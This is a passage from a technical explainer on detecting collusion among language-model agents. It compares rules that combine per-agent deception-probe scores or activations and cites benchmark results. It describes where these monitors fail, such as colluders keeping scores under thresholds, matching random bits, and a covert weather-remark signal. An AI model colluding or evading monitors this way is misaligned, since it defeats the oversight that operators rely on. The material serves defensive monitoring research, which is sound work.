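In the earlier example, if Agents A and B are the only possible colluders, the best rule adds their two scores and catches 42% of collusion at a 1% false alarm rate. But if C and D are colluding instead, the same rule raises an alarm only 1% of the time, because it doesn't use their scores. A rule that uses only C's and D's scores has the opposite problem. No rule can be the best in both cases, so this simplified setting has no uniformly most powerful test. For the broader problem of detecting collusion,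 Rose and colleagues write that they know of no proof that such a test exists.

An operator could settle for the rule that works best on average. *On combinatorial testing problems* (Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues, 2009) studies independent, normally distributed numbers, an unknown subset of which may have a raised mean. It defines a test's risk as its false alarm rate plus its average miss rate over all candidate subsets. For subsets of K numbers whose means are raised by μ standard deviations, the paper gives the test with the lowest risk. Applied to agents, this test adds up the scores in each candidate group to get a total x, calculates e^(μx − Kμ²/2), and raises an alarm if the average of these values over all candidate groups is above 1.

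This rule still requires the operator to know how much collusion raises the scores. The table shows the averages for two possible runs of a four-agent committee, assuming that any colluding group is a pair.

| Scores of Agents A, B, C and D | If collusion raises scores by 0.5 | If collusion raises scores by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 2, 2, −2, −2 | 1.5 | 9.1 |

Four slightly raised scores are more suspicious than two high and two low ones if collusion has a weak effect on the scores, but less suspicious if the effect is strong. An operator who does not know the size of the effect cannot tell which run is more suspicious or where to set the threshold.

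Group size also matters. Addario-Berry and colleagues warn that if the candidate subsets differ greatly in size, the large ones become much easier to detect and the small ones hardly affect the result. With eight agents, only 28 of the 247 possible groups of two or more are pairs, so a test that weighted every group equally would put just 11% of the weight on pairs, even if two-agent collusion were the most likely kind.

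Timing creates the same difficulty. In the revised version, Rose and colleagues compare agents that collude rarely but with a very strong signal to agents that collude almost constantly but with a very weak one. The monitor should use an agent's highest score over time in the first case and the sum of its scores in the second.

No rule works well when collusion raises the agents' scores too little. Addario-Berry and colleagues prove a lower limit on the risk of any test. For two colluders, it implies that if collusion raises their scores by less than about 0.76 standard deviations, the false alarm rate and the average miss rate must add up to at least 50%. An operator could improve on this only with more information, such as more rounds of conversation or a better probe.

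These results all assume that collusion raises the agents' scores and that the scores are otherwise independent. The agents with matching random bits would violate both assumptions, and adding up their scores or taking the highest would not detect their collusion. If an operator doesn't know whether collusion will raise individual scores or only make the agents more alike, they have to test for both.

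## Combining the scores: decision-level fusion

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, showed how to combine yes-or-no reports from unreliable sensors that monitor for the same event. If a sensor misses the event with probability M and raises a false alarm with probability F, a yes from it adds log((1 − M)/F) to a running total, and a no adds log(M/(1 − F)), which is negative for any useful sensor. The system raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The most reliable sensors get the largest weights (*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks*, 2013).

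The total is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reports are if the event is happening than if it is not. Suppose a hospital ward has four smoke detectors that each miss 20% of fires and have a 10% chance of a false alarm. A ringing detector multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and a silent one by 0.2/0.9, or 0.222. Two ringing and two silent detectors give a ratio of about 3.2.

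In a committee of four agents, each probe monitors a different agent. If two of the agents are colluding, the probes on the other two shouldn't flag them, so the missing flags are not evidence against collusion. Suppose the probes have the same error rates as the smoke detectors, and each of the six pairs of agents is equally likely to be the colluding one. If the probes flag two agents and not the other two, the likelihood ratio is about 12, compared with 3.2 for the smoke detectors. A fusion rule for collusion therefore has to account for uncertainty about which agents are colluding.

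In *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that combine raw data, extracted features or decisions. Wireless sensors usually send decisions because they have little power and bandwidth. An operator that runs all the agents on its own servers isn't short of either, but it is short of labelled runs. Rose and colleagues have only 86 committee runs for training in the revised version of their study. A rule that works on four scores needs far fewer examples than one that works on thousands of activations.

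The examples below measure scores in standard deviations above the average honest agent, so honest scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Peak Suspicion

Peak Suspicion is the highest deception score in the group:

S = max(s₁, …, sₙ)

Rose and colleagues justify it in the revised version as a generalised likelihood ratio test. An ordinary likelihood ratio test compares two fully specified explanations of the data. The generalised test allows for unknown parameters by setting each to the value that fits the data best.

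Their model assumes that honest scores are independent and normally distributed, with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under collusion, one unknown member of the group has a mean of μ + δ, and everyone else still looks honest. If that member's score is s, the log likelihood ratio is

δ(s − μ)/σ² − δ²/(2σ²).

For a score above μ, this is largest when δ = s − μ, where it equals (s − μ)²/(2σ²). The agent with the highest score gives the largest ratio, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the highest score.

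The model assumes that at most one colluder has a raised score, and the rule does not take a second raised score into account. With four agents, the threshold for 1% false alarms is 2.8. Two colluders that each score 2.7 fall below it, although fewer than 1 in 10,000 honest committees would have two scores that high. In the first version of their paper, Rose and colleagues warn that colluders could deliberately keep their individual scores below the threshold.

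Peak Suspicion also depends on knowing how honest agents normally score. If reading code raises every agent's score by 1.2, the 2.8 threshold gives false alarms on about 20% of honest committees.

A third weakness is that the highest honest score tends to rise with the number of agents. If each honest score stays below a threshold c with probability Φ(c), all n stay below it with probability Φ(c)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.99 gives the thresholds in the table. The last column assumes that two agents collude and that their scores average 3.

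| Agents in the group | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Collusion caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 82% |
| 100 | 3.7 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 20% |

The threshold rises slowly as the group grows, but a pair of colluders that would be fairly easy to catch on a committee would usually go undetected in a group of 1,000.

### Deception Split

Deception Split measures the gap between the top half and the bottom half of a four-agent committee. If s₍₁₎ is the highest score and s₍₄₎ the lowest, then

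S = (s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎)/2 − (s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)/2.

The rule assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude, and that collusion raises both of their scores by the same unknown amount. It does not require an estimate of the average honest score, because anything that raises all four scores equally cancels out.

It too is a generalised likelihood ratio test if the scores are independent and normal. It compares the best fit with a single mean for all agents, which assumes no collusion, to the best fit with one mean for the colluders and another for the honest agents. The log likelihood ratio is the reduction in squared error from using two means instead of one, divided by 2σ².

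If four agents score 2.9, 2.5, 0.1 and −0.3, their mean is 1.3 and the squared distances from it add up to 8.00. The squared distances add up to only 0.16 when measured from separate means, 2.7 for the top two agents and −0.1 for the bottom two. The reduction, 7.84, is the square of the difference between those means, 2.8, which we call the split. The reduction equals split² for any four scores divided into two pairs, and choosing the two highest scorers as the colluding pair makes the split as large as possible. The log likelihood ratio is therefore split²/(2σ²), or 3.92 when σ = 1.

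The formula works less well if only one colluder follows through, because it then averages a high score with an ordinary one. If all four agents collude and score equally high, the split is zero.

The two rules performed differently in NARCBench's software-release setting. With Qwen3-32B in the revised version, Peak Suspicion had an AUROC of 0.32 and Deception Split 0.73. The highest score thus tended to be lower in the collusion runs, but the gap between agents tended to be wider. The setting has at most 12 runs, so both figures are rough.

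### The Asymmetry Probe

Rose and colleagues' third rule, the Asymmetry Probe, is a logistic regression on four numbers calculated from the deception scores: their variance, range and mean, and the Deception Split. The rule has no derivation. Training it on the CORE runs lets the data determine which kind of unevenness matters, but the training examples are all committees of four with two colluders or none.

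Variance, range and split all measure how far apart the scores are, and only the mean rises when all the agents score high together. As a rough illustration, suppose the classifier added up the four numbers. A committee whose agents all scored 3.0 would total 3.0, while an average honest committee would total about 4.1, because even honest agents' scores differ. The classifier would then rate a committee with four very high scores as less suspicious than an ordinary one.

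The range of honest scores grows with group size. It averages about 2.1 with four agents and 2.8 with eight, so a threshold chosen for small groups would give more false alarms on larger ones.

### Scanning for groups of any size

An operator rarely knows how many agents are colluding. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) addresses this with two scan statistics, which search many possible groups of agents for the one that looks most unusual. Statisticians developed the method to find unusual regions on a map.

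Their CA-T rule compares the mean score of each candidate group C with the mean of everyone else:

S(C) = (mean of C − mean of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

|C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside the group. Averages of fewer scores vary more, and the square root corrects for this. The committee's result is the largest S(C), and the group that produces it is the list of suspects. For any group size, the best group consists of the highest-scoring agents, so a monitor watching 20 agents needs to check only 19 groups instead of about a million.

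For two suspects out of four, the square root is √(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, so CA-T equals Deception Split. CA-T also closely matches a formula for an unknown number of colluders that Rose and colleagues derive in an appendix to the revised version but do not test. Their formula differs mainly in considering only groups of two or more, whereas CA-T also considers single agents.

CA-GLR, the second rule, starts from typical scores for both kinds of agent. It calculates how much more probable each agent's score x is for a colluder than for an honest agent:

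ℓ = log N(x; μ₁, σ₁) − log N(x; μ₀, σ₀)

N is the normal distribution's density, with the colluders' mean and standard deviation in the first term and the honest agents' in the second. The committee's result is the sum of the positive values of ℓ, and the agents with positive values are the suspects. The rule always picks at least one suspect and leaves out at least one agent.

If colluders average 2 and both standard deviations are 1, ℓ simplifies to 2x − 2, so any agent that scores above 1 becomes a suspect. If colluders' scores vary more than honest ones, even a very low score can count as evidence of collusion. With a standard deviation of 2 for colluders, for example, a score of −3 does, because it is less likely to come from an honest agent than from a colluder.

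### Three committees under each rule

The table applies the rules to three committees. It uses the simplified version of CA-GLR, and its thresholds allow a 1% false-alarm rate if honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed.

| Rule | Threshold | Scores 2.9, 2.5, 0.1, −0.3 | Scores 4.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 | Scores 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 2.8 | 2.9 (alarm) | 4.0 (alarm) | 3.0 (alarm) |
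| Deception Split | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0 |
| CA-T | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 (alarm) | 0 |
| CA-GLR | 4.4 | 6.8 (alarm) | 6.0 (alarm) | 12.0 (alarm) |

The Asymmetry Probe's result depends on the weights it learned, but its inputs are easy to calculate:

| Scores | Variance | Range | Split | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9, 2.5, 0.1, −0.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 4.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
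| 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Deception Split narrowly misses the committee with two high scores, even though it was designed for that pattern. Any four scores, once sorted, have a gap between the top and bottom pairs. This gap averages 1.3 on honest committees and reaches 2.8 on about 1.5% of them. Deception Split also has to estimate the normal level of scores from the same four agents. CA-GLR is given that level, so it can treat the two high scores, 2.9 and 2.5, as separate pieces of evidence.

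When one agent scores 4.0 and the others look ordinary, the scores alone don't determine whether that agent is colluding. It may have a partner that the probe missed, or it may be deceiving the committee on its own, which isn't collusion.

Four equally high scores could also mean either that all four agents are colluding or that the committee is discussing a harmless topic that raises everyone's score. Peak Suspicion and CA-GLR raise an alarm in both cases, while Deception Split and CA-T raise one in neither. An operator who trusts the baseline from earlier honest runs should prefer the first two rules, but one who keeps moving the monitor to new kinds of work has more reason to use the other two.

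### Scores that depend on each other

All of these thresholds assume independent scores, but one heated remark in the shared conversation can raise several agents' scores at once.

Suppose an honest committee of four agents divides into two camps of two. If scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each camp and are independent between camps, the Deception Split threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gives 2.9%. An ordinary disagreement can then look like a colluding pair. If all four scores instead have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the gaps between agents shrink and the false alarm rate falls to about 0.01%. The threshold is then higher than necessary and misses collusion that a lower one would catch.

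Sensor engineers faced the same difficulty. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated yes-or-no reports. The extended rule requires a correlation for every group of two or more sensors, both for when the event is happening and for when it is not. With eight sensors, that means 247 correlations in each case.

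If the scores are normally distributed, the correlations between pairs are enough to describe how they depend on each other. Rose and colleagues note that a better test would reweight the scores using an estimate of how they vary together, but they keep the simpler rules. An operator can correct the false alarm rate by setting the threshold using real honest runs. This doesn't change how a rule ranks the runs, so a committee whose honest agents split into two camps would still look more suspicious than it should.

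### Results for different numbers of colluders

The natural way to extend Deception Split to larger groups is to subtract the mean of the remaining scores from the mean of the two highest. The table shows the results for a committee of eight if every colluder scores 3 and every honest agent scores 0.

| Colluders | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split | CA-T | CA-GLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
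| 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 24 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 28 |

Deception Split shrinks as the number of colluders grows because additional colluders raise the average score of the other agents. CA-T is strongest when the committee is evenly divided between colluders and honest agents. With seven colluders, there is only one honest agent to compare them with.

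Mohsin and Rahman found a similar pattern in tests on committees of three to eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B. They gave the brief to at least one agent but never to all of them. Their 1,000 collusion attempts include failed ones, and their 1,900 runs without collusion include some where agents declined to collude and some where agents coordinated privately for honest reasons. They also trained the probe on non-colluding runs like these, and scored each run after the discussion but before the vote.

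At a 1% false alarm rate, Peak Suspicion detected 86% of the attempts, CA-GLR 85% and CA-T 76%. All three had an AUROC of 0.99. With two to seven colluders, recall stayed between 82% and 95% for Peak Suspicion and CA-GLR, and between 70% and 91% for CA-T, which did worst with seven. Deception Split worked best with two colluders and much worse with larger groups. A lone agent with the brief was the hardest to detect.

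The success of Peak Suspicion suggests that one colluder's score was usually high enough to reveal the collusion, so the more elaborate rules added little. However, these scores mostly reflect which agents received the brief, and detecting that is easier than detecting a decision to collude.

Rose and colleagues got much weaker results in the revised version when they enlarged the TRANSFER and STEGO groups to eight agents, with two, three or four colluders. But all three of their rules still scored 1.00 on the blackjack game. The table compares the AUROC on the TRANSFER work settings for eight agents and for the usual four.

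| Rule | 2 of 4 colluding | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The extra honest agents explain only a small part of this decline. If scores were independent and normally distributed, adding four honest agents to a group of four would lower Peak Suspicion's AUROC from 0.84 to just under 0.8. The observed AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing, so the deception scores themselves probably separated colluders from honest agents less well in the larger groups.

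Rose and colleagues suggest that Deception Split and the Asymmetry Probe work best when colluders are a clear minority, since both scored lower with four colluders than with three. This makes sense if Deception Split always compares the top two agents with the rest. A rule that compared the top four with the bottom four should do best on an evenly divided group.

The two studies are compatible. Mohsin and Rahman trained and tested their probe on committees of many sizes, while the TRANSFER results also cover how well a probe trained on committees works in other settings. If the scores no longer separate colluders from honest agents, a better way of combining them can't fix the problem.

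### Naming the colluders

An alarm for the whole committee may be enough to stop a vote, but an operator who wants to replace the colluders has to know which agents they are. Mohsin and Rahman scored the list of suspects by its Jaccard overlap with the list of real colluders, which is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If Agents A and B are colluding and the monitor flags A, B and C, the overlap is 2/3.

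CA-T had an overlap of 1.00 and CA-GLR had 0.92. Neither method was given the number of colluders. A classifier run on the agents' messages reached 0.56, and the best language-model judge reached 0.29. Peak Suspicion flags only the highest-scoring agent, so its overlap can't exceed 1/2 with two colluders or 1/7 with seven.

CA-T therefore caught fewer attempts than CA-GLR but identified the colluders better. This can happen when all the scores shift together. Adding 1.2 to each score in the earlier example gives 4.1, 3.7, 1.3 and 0.9. CA-T still flags the top two agents because the gaps between the scores are unchanged. CA-GLR now flags three because the third agent's score has risen above CA-GLR's cut-off of 1.

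The perfect overlap calls for the same caution as the recall figures, because it largely shows that CA-T can pick out the agents that received the brief. CA-T also lists suspects for every committee, including honest ones, so the list means little unless the committee's result has crossed the alarm threshold.

### What one score per agent leaves out

A deception score reduces thousands of activations to one number. In the earlier example with two activations, Agents A and B both scored 1.0, although their standardised activations were (−0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.2). A rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish two high-scoring agents in similar internal states from two in very different ones.

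This matters because two agents can deceive a committee independently. One might secretly favour Supplier A and the other Supplier B, with neither knowing about the other. If they scored 2.9 and 2.5, every rule in this section would treat them like a colluding pair with the same scores.

The score also stays the same when activations move at right angles to the deception direction. In the same example, where that direction was (0.6, 0.8), Agent A's score would still be 1.0 if collusion moved its activations from (−0.2, 1.4) to (−4.2, 4.4).

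## Classifying all agents' activations together: centralised fusion

Centralised fusion keeps the information that a deception score discards, because its classifier receives every agent's full activations. Researchers who combine different kinds of data, such as images and sound, call this "early fusion" and call decision-level fusion "late fusion".

A monitor calculates deception scores from activations, so any rule that uses the scores is also a rule that uses the activations. In theory, the best possible centralised classifier is therefore at least as good as the best possible rule for combining scores. It will be better if collusion changes the activations in a way that the scores miss. In the earlier example, where Agent A's activations moved but its score stayed at 1.0, a classifier with access to both agents' activations could detect the change.

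*Progressive Fusion for Multimodal Integration* (2022) makes a similar point about linear models with two inputs. Late fusion transforms each input separately before joining them, whereas early fusion joins them first, so an early-fusion model can compute some functions that a late-fusion model of the same design cannot.

### Why more inputs can make a classifier worse

The theoretical argument concerns the best possible classifier, but an operator has to train a real one on a limited number of examples. Qwen3-32B provides 5,120 activations per agent, so a classifier for a committee of four has 4 × 5,120 = 20,480 inputs. The revised version of Rose and colleagues' study has only 86 labelled runs for training, or one run for every 238 inputs.

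Suppose collusion raises a committee's deception score by 2 standard deviations, and also raises a second number, which the score ignores, by 2 standard deviations. The other 20,478 numbers have nothing to do with collusion and vary independently. A simple classifier weights each number by how much its average differs between the collusion runs and the control runs. If half of the training runs involve collusion, its AUROC on new runs would be roughly as follows:

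| Training runs | Deception score only | All 20,480 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

With 86 runs, the full classifier gives each irrelevant number a small weight by chance, and the combined effect of these weights outweighs that of the two useful numbers. It needs about 10,000 runs to match the score. Real activations are strongly correlated, so they behave like a smaller set of numbers, and the loss in performance should be less extreme.

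Results from other fields are mixed. *Probabilistic Sensor Fusion for Ambient Assisted Living* (2017) cites an earlier comparison in which late fusion was slightly better at recognising most concepts, but early fusion had a larger advantage on the rest. *Trimodal Deep Learning for Glioma Survival Prediction* (2026) found that early fusion of tissue images, gene expression and brain scans predicted survival better than late fusion, scoring 0.854 against 0.804. With only tissue images and gene expression, late fusion was slightly better. Which works better depends on the number of inputs and examples, and on how the useful information is spread across the inputs.

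### Sorted Concatenation

Rose and colleagues test one form of centralised fusion, called Sorted Concatenation. It has five steps:

1. Calculate each agent's deception score with the linear probe.
2. Sort the agents from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Join their standardised activations, in that order, into one long list.
4. Reduce the list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA).
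5. Standardise the 50 numbers and use logistic regression to estimate the probability that the run involves collusion.

The table shows the first two steps for a model with two activations per token and the deception direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Agent | Standardised activations | Deception score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −1.0) | −0.5 | 4 |
| B | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | 1 |
| C | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.2 | 3 |
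| D | (1.0, 1.5) | 1.8 | 2 |

The joined list is (2.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.5, −1.0, 0.5, 0.5, −1.0). With Qwen3-32B, it would have 20,480 numbers instead of eight.

PCA finds the directions in which the joined lists differ most from run to run, and describes each run by its position along the top 50. The logistic regression is then trained on whole runs, including the control runs, which are not used to train the deception probe. In the first version, Rose and colleagues also set the penalty on large weights 100 times higher for this classifier than for the deception probe, which limits how closely the classifier can fit the training runs.

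### What the sorting does

A classifier that depends on the order in which the four agents are listed might learn the colluders' usual positions. In CORE, the colluders are always the first two agents. In TRANSFER's research-report scenarios they are the first and third, so a classifier relying on the first two positions would use activations from one colluder and one honest agent. Sorting the agents by deception score removes their identities and original order. The first position then always holds the agent that looks most like a colluder, even in a control run.

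Sorting also makes the method a hybrid, as Rose and colleagues acknowledge in the first version. It uses full activations, but the probe's scores determine their order. If Agent D's second activation rose from 1.5 to 1.9, its score would rise to about 2.1 and it would swap places with Agent B. The first four numbers in the list would change from (2.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.5) to (1.0, 1.9, 2.0, 1.0), even though only one activation changed.

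The order is probably more reliable in training than in use. Rose and colleagues train the probe and the run classifier on the same collusion runs. Because the probe has already been fitted to those runs, the colluders should nearly always take the first two positions. On an unfamiliar task, an honest agent may outrank a colluder, which gives the classifier a mixture that was rare in its training data.

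### What the classifier can combine

PCA, standardisation and logistic regression only add up weighted numbers before the final conversion to a probability. The whole calculation therefore comes down to one total:

b + w₁·z₍₁₎ + w₂·z₍₂₎ + w₃·z₍₃₎ + w₄·z₍₄₎

Here z₍₁₎ is the highest-scoring agent's list of activations, z₍₄₎ is the lowest-scoring agent's, and b is a constant. In effect, the classifier learns a separate direction for each position in the ranking.

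Two of the rules for combining scores are special cases of this formula. If w₁ is the deception direction and the other weights are zero, the total gives the same ranking of runs as Peak Suspicion. If w₁ and w₂ are half the deception direction and w₃ and w₄ are minus half of it, the total gives the same ranking as Deception Split. Sorted Concatenation could therefore match either rule if the 50 components preserve the deception scores. When it does worse, as on TRANSFER with Qwen3-32B in the revised version (0.82 against 0.88 for Deception Split), the cause must be the PCA or the training, because the activations contain everything Deception Split uses.

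The formula also cannot check whether two agents match, because it adds up contributions from different agents but never multiplies one agent's activations by another's. In the earlier example, two colluders copy their outputs from a shared list of random bits. Suppose one activation is +1 when an agent's bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0, and nothing else about the colluders is unusual. Each colluder's activation is equally likely to be +1 or −1, just like an honest agent's, so no choice of weights would give an AUROC above 0.5. A classifier that could multiply activations, such as a neural network, might detect the match, but it would need more runs to find the right pattern among many more possible ones.

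### Overfitting to committees

Reducing 20,480 inputs to 50 eases the shortage of data but does not solve it. If someone labelled the 86 runs by tossing a coin, there would still be about a 96% chance that some weighting of the 50 components could separate the two labels perfectly, according to a counting theorem by Thomas Cover. With all 20,480 inputs, perfect separation would be practically certain. As with the deception probe, a perfect fit to the training runs is therefore almost no evidence that the classifier works, though the heavy penalty on large weights reduces the risk of overfitting.

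PCA can also keep the wrong information, because it does not use the labels. It selects the directions in which runs differ most, and in CORE these may reflect the topic of discussion, so a small but consistent effect of collusion could be lost. In the earlier example with two useful numbers, a classifier trained on 86 runs would reach an AUROC of about 0.96 if the 50 components kept both numbers, but only 0.87 if they kept just the deception score.

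Testing on held-out CORE domains is a good check on whether the classifier has merely learned the subject matter, but those runs are all committee votes. The classifier can use any pattern that accompanies collusion on committees, including patterns that don't indicate collusion in a code review. With so few runs, the training data provide little basis for favouring patterns that would carry over to other tasks.

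Weights that did no harm in training can also distort the total on new tasks. Suppose one component ranges from −2 to 2 on committees and has a weight of 0.1, so it never changes the total by more than 0.2. If computer code raises that component to between 10 and 20, it adds between 1 and 2 to the total. The average increase would make a threshold chosen on committees too low, and the variation would make the ranking of code-review runs less accurate. Deception scores can shift too, but only through changes along a single direction in activation space.

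In the first version, Rose and colleagues suggest that Sorted Concatenation works well when colluders' activations differ broadly from honest agents', and poorly when they differ only along the deception direction. This is plausible because a broad difference is likely to survive PCA and affect many inputs, while a narrow one may be obscured by thousands of irrelevant numbers.

### Groups of other sizes

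A classifier trained on four Qwen3-32B agents takes 20,480 inputs, but eight agents produce 40,960 and two produce 10,240. An operator would need a separate classifier for each group size, or some way to adapt the inputs. Rose and colleagues report results for Sorted Concatenation with eight agents and in the two-agent environment that Shi and colleagues designed, but they don't explain how they adapted the method. Rules based on scores avoid this problem. Mohsin and Rahman, for example, used the same scan statistics on committees of three to eight agents.

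Some neural networks are designed to accept a set of inputs in any order. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies teams of robots, gives Deep Sets and Set Transformer as examples. Deep Sets applies the same function to every member and adds up the results, so the size of the group can vary. Set Transformer uses attention, which lets the network weigh each member's information in light of the others'. The attention probe that Rose and colleagues tested, by contrast, scores one agent at a time without comparing agents.

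A network that ignores the agents' order may still represent coordination poorly. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* points out that a robot controller that gives every robot the same output is consistent under reordering, yet may not represent any meaningful coordination. A collusion detector that just averaged the agents' activations would have a similar weakness, and it would also dilute the signal in large groups. If two colluders each have the same activation raised by 2 standard deviations, the group average rises by 2 of its own standard deviations with four agents, but by only 0.4 with 100.

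*BlindGuard* (2025) uses a network to detect malicious agents. The network combines information about each agent, the agents directly connected to it and the whole system, because malicious agents may coordinate or influence others indirectly. But its input is the text of the agents' responses, and it classifies individual agents. It is an open question whether a similar design could detect collusion from activations, and it would probably need far more than 86 labelled runs.

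### Moving and storing activations

Centralised fusion also means sending more data to the monitor. *Multimodal Methods for Analyzing Learning and Training Environments* (2024), a review of 73 papers, notes that early fusion often requires too many resources because raw data usually has more dimensions than processed output. Only three of the papers used early fusion, while eight used late fusion.

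For activations, the cost depends mostly on how many tokens the operator keeps. Take the hospital group with 2,000 committee runs a day, and suppose that four agents each write three messages of 500 tokens. Storing the activations from five layers of Qwen3-32B, at two bytes per number, would take:

| What the operator stores | Per run | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every token of each message | 307 MB | 614 GB |
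| Last token of each message | 0.6 MB | 1.2 GB |

Sorted Concatenation needs only the last token's activations, so storage should not be a serious obstacle. Storage matters more for research, where keeping extra tokens and layers lets researchers try new detectors on old runs. Mohsin and Rahman left about 120 GB of raw activations out of their public data and released a script to regenerate them.

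### Agents built on different models

A harder problem arises when the agents run on different models. Qwen3-32B produces 5,120 activations per token at each layer and GPT-OSS-120b produces 2,880, so their activations can't fill the same set of classifier inputs. Even if the counts matched, the hundredth activation in one model would have no particular connection to the hundredth in another, because each model develops its own internal coordinates in training.

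Rose and colleagues ran into this problem in the revised version, when they applied detectors trained on Qwen3-32B to groups of GPT-OSS-120b agents. They truncated the lists to the shorter length, which discarded 2,240 of Qwen3's 5,120 numbers. The experiment imitated part of the Hugging Face incident by letting agents find a request for help on a message board and post a solution. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.65, but only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution, and Rose and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. With so few positive cases and no known match between the two models' coordinates, the result is very weak evidence that the classifier transfers.

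That experiment moved a detector from one model to another, but each group still ran on a single model. In a group of different models, a centralised classifier would have to learn which model occupies each position, and sorting the agents by deception score would keep changing the model in each position. The operator might need labelled runs for every combination of models.

Decision-level fusion works better here because each model can have its own probe. The operator can express each score as the number of standard deviations above the average for honest agents running the same model, then combine the scores as usual. Other methods that examine agents one at a time have the same advantage. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called AcMAS that looks for unusual activations in individual agents, so an operator could set a separate baseline for each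 model.

Methods that compare agents directly face the same obstacle as centralised fusion. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) requires all agents in a group to run on the same model so that their activations share coordinates, and leaves mixed groups to future work. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tested both kinds of group, using a monitor that combines several signals to detect covert coordination among bidders in an auction. The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when all bidders ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones.

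## Comparing agents' activations with each other: correlation-based detection

Correlation-based detection directly checks whether two agents' activations match, which Sorted Concatenation cannot do because it adds the agents' activations together. Rose and colleagues test one such method, Activation Alignment. It does not use a deception direction, so it does not need the labelled colluders required to find that direction.

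### Activation Alignment

The method uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers (vectors) point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. If Agent A's activations are (2, 1) and Agent B's are (1, 2), their similarity is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/(√5 × √5) = 0.8. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

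Activation Alignment is the average similarity over all pairs of agents:

S = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The sum includes each pair once, so a committee of four has six similarities to average.

Comparing agents' activations with each other can reveal differences that don't appear in their deception scores. In the earlier example with two activations, both colluders had a deception score of 1.0, but their standardised activations, (−0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.2), had a cosine similarity of 0.

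Rose and colleagues expect the method to work because sending or reading a hidden signal changes how an agent processes the conversation. In one of their blackjack sessions, an agent complained about the weather to tell its partner to sit out the next hand, but to the honest players the complaint was small talk. The researchers argue that this difference in processing should shift the average similarity even if every deception score looks normal. However, they call the method a heuristic and do not specify whether the average should rise or fall.

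### Why the average can move either way

On a committee with two colluders, one of the six pairs consists of both colluders, one consists of both honest agents, and the other four are mixed. Suppose all six similarities are normally 0.90, and collusion raises the colluding pair's to 0.94. The average then depends mostly on the mixed pairs:

| Effect of collusion | Colluding pair | Each mixed pair | Honest pair | Average |
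|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mixed pairs become less similar | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mixed pairs become slightly less similar | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mixed pairs become more similar | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

In the third row, the changes cancel out and the collusion is invisible.

Colluders' activations may diverge from those of honest agents because colluders are pursuing a different goal. But Rose and colleagues observed that in the stock scenarios, the colluders' story often appeared in the honest analysts' reports, which could make the activations of mixed pairs (one colluder and one honest agent) more alike.

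The revised version's results fit this explanation. With Qwen3-32B, Activation Alignment had an AUROC of 0.28 in the software-release setting and 0.71 in the news setting. The average therefore seems to have moved in opposite directions in the two settings, though each has at most 12 runs. Rose and colleagues likewise attribute the method's weak results on TRANSFER with Llama-3.1-70B to an inconsistent direction of change.

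An operator could raise an alarm whenever the average is unusually high or low. The operator would need to know what is normal for the task, because cosine similarity also depends on what all the agents have in common. Suppose that reading computer code adds 3 to each of the two activations of Agents A and B in the first example. Their activations become (5, 4) and (4, 5), and their similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.98, although the difference between the agents has not changed.

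Different instructions can also lower the average. In the blackjack game, the two colluders have different system prompts from the honest players and from each other, so their activations may differ before anyone sends a signal. In the TRANSFER work settings, agents often have different roles even in the control runs. This difference may partly explain why Activation Alignment separated the blackjack runs perfectly with Qwen3-32B but performed no better than chance on the work settings overall.

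### Larger groups

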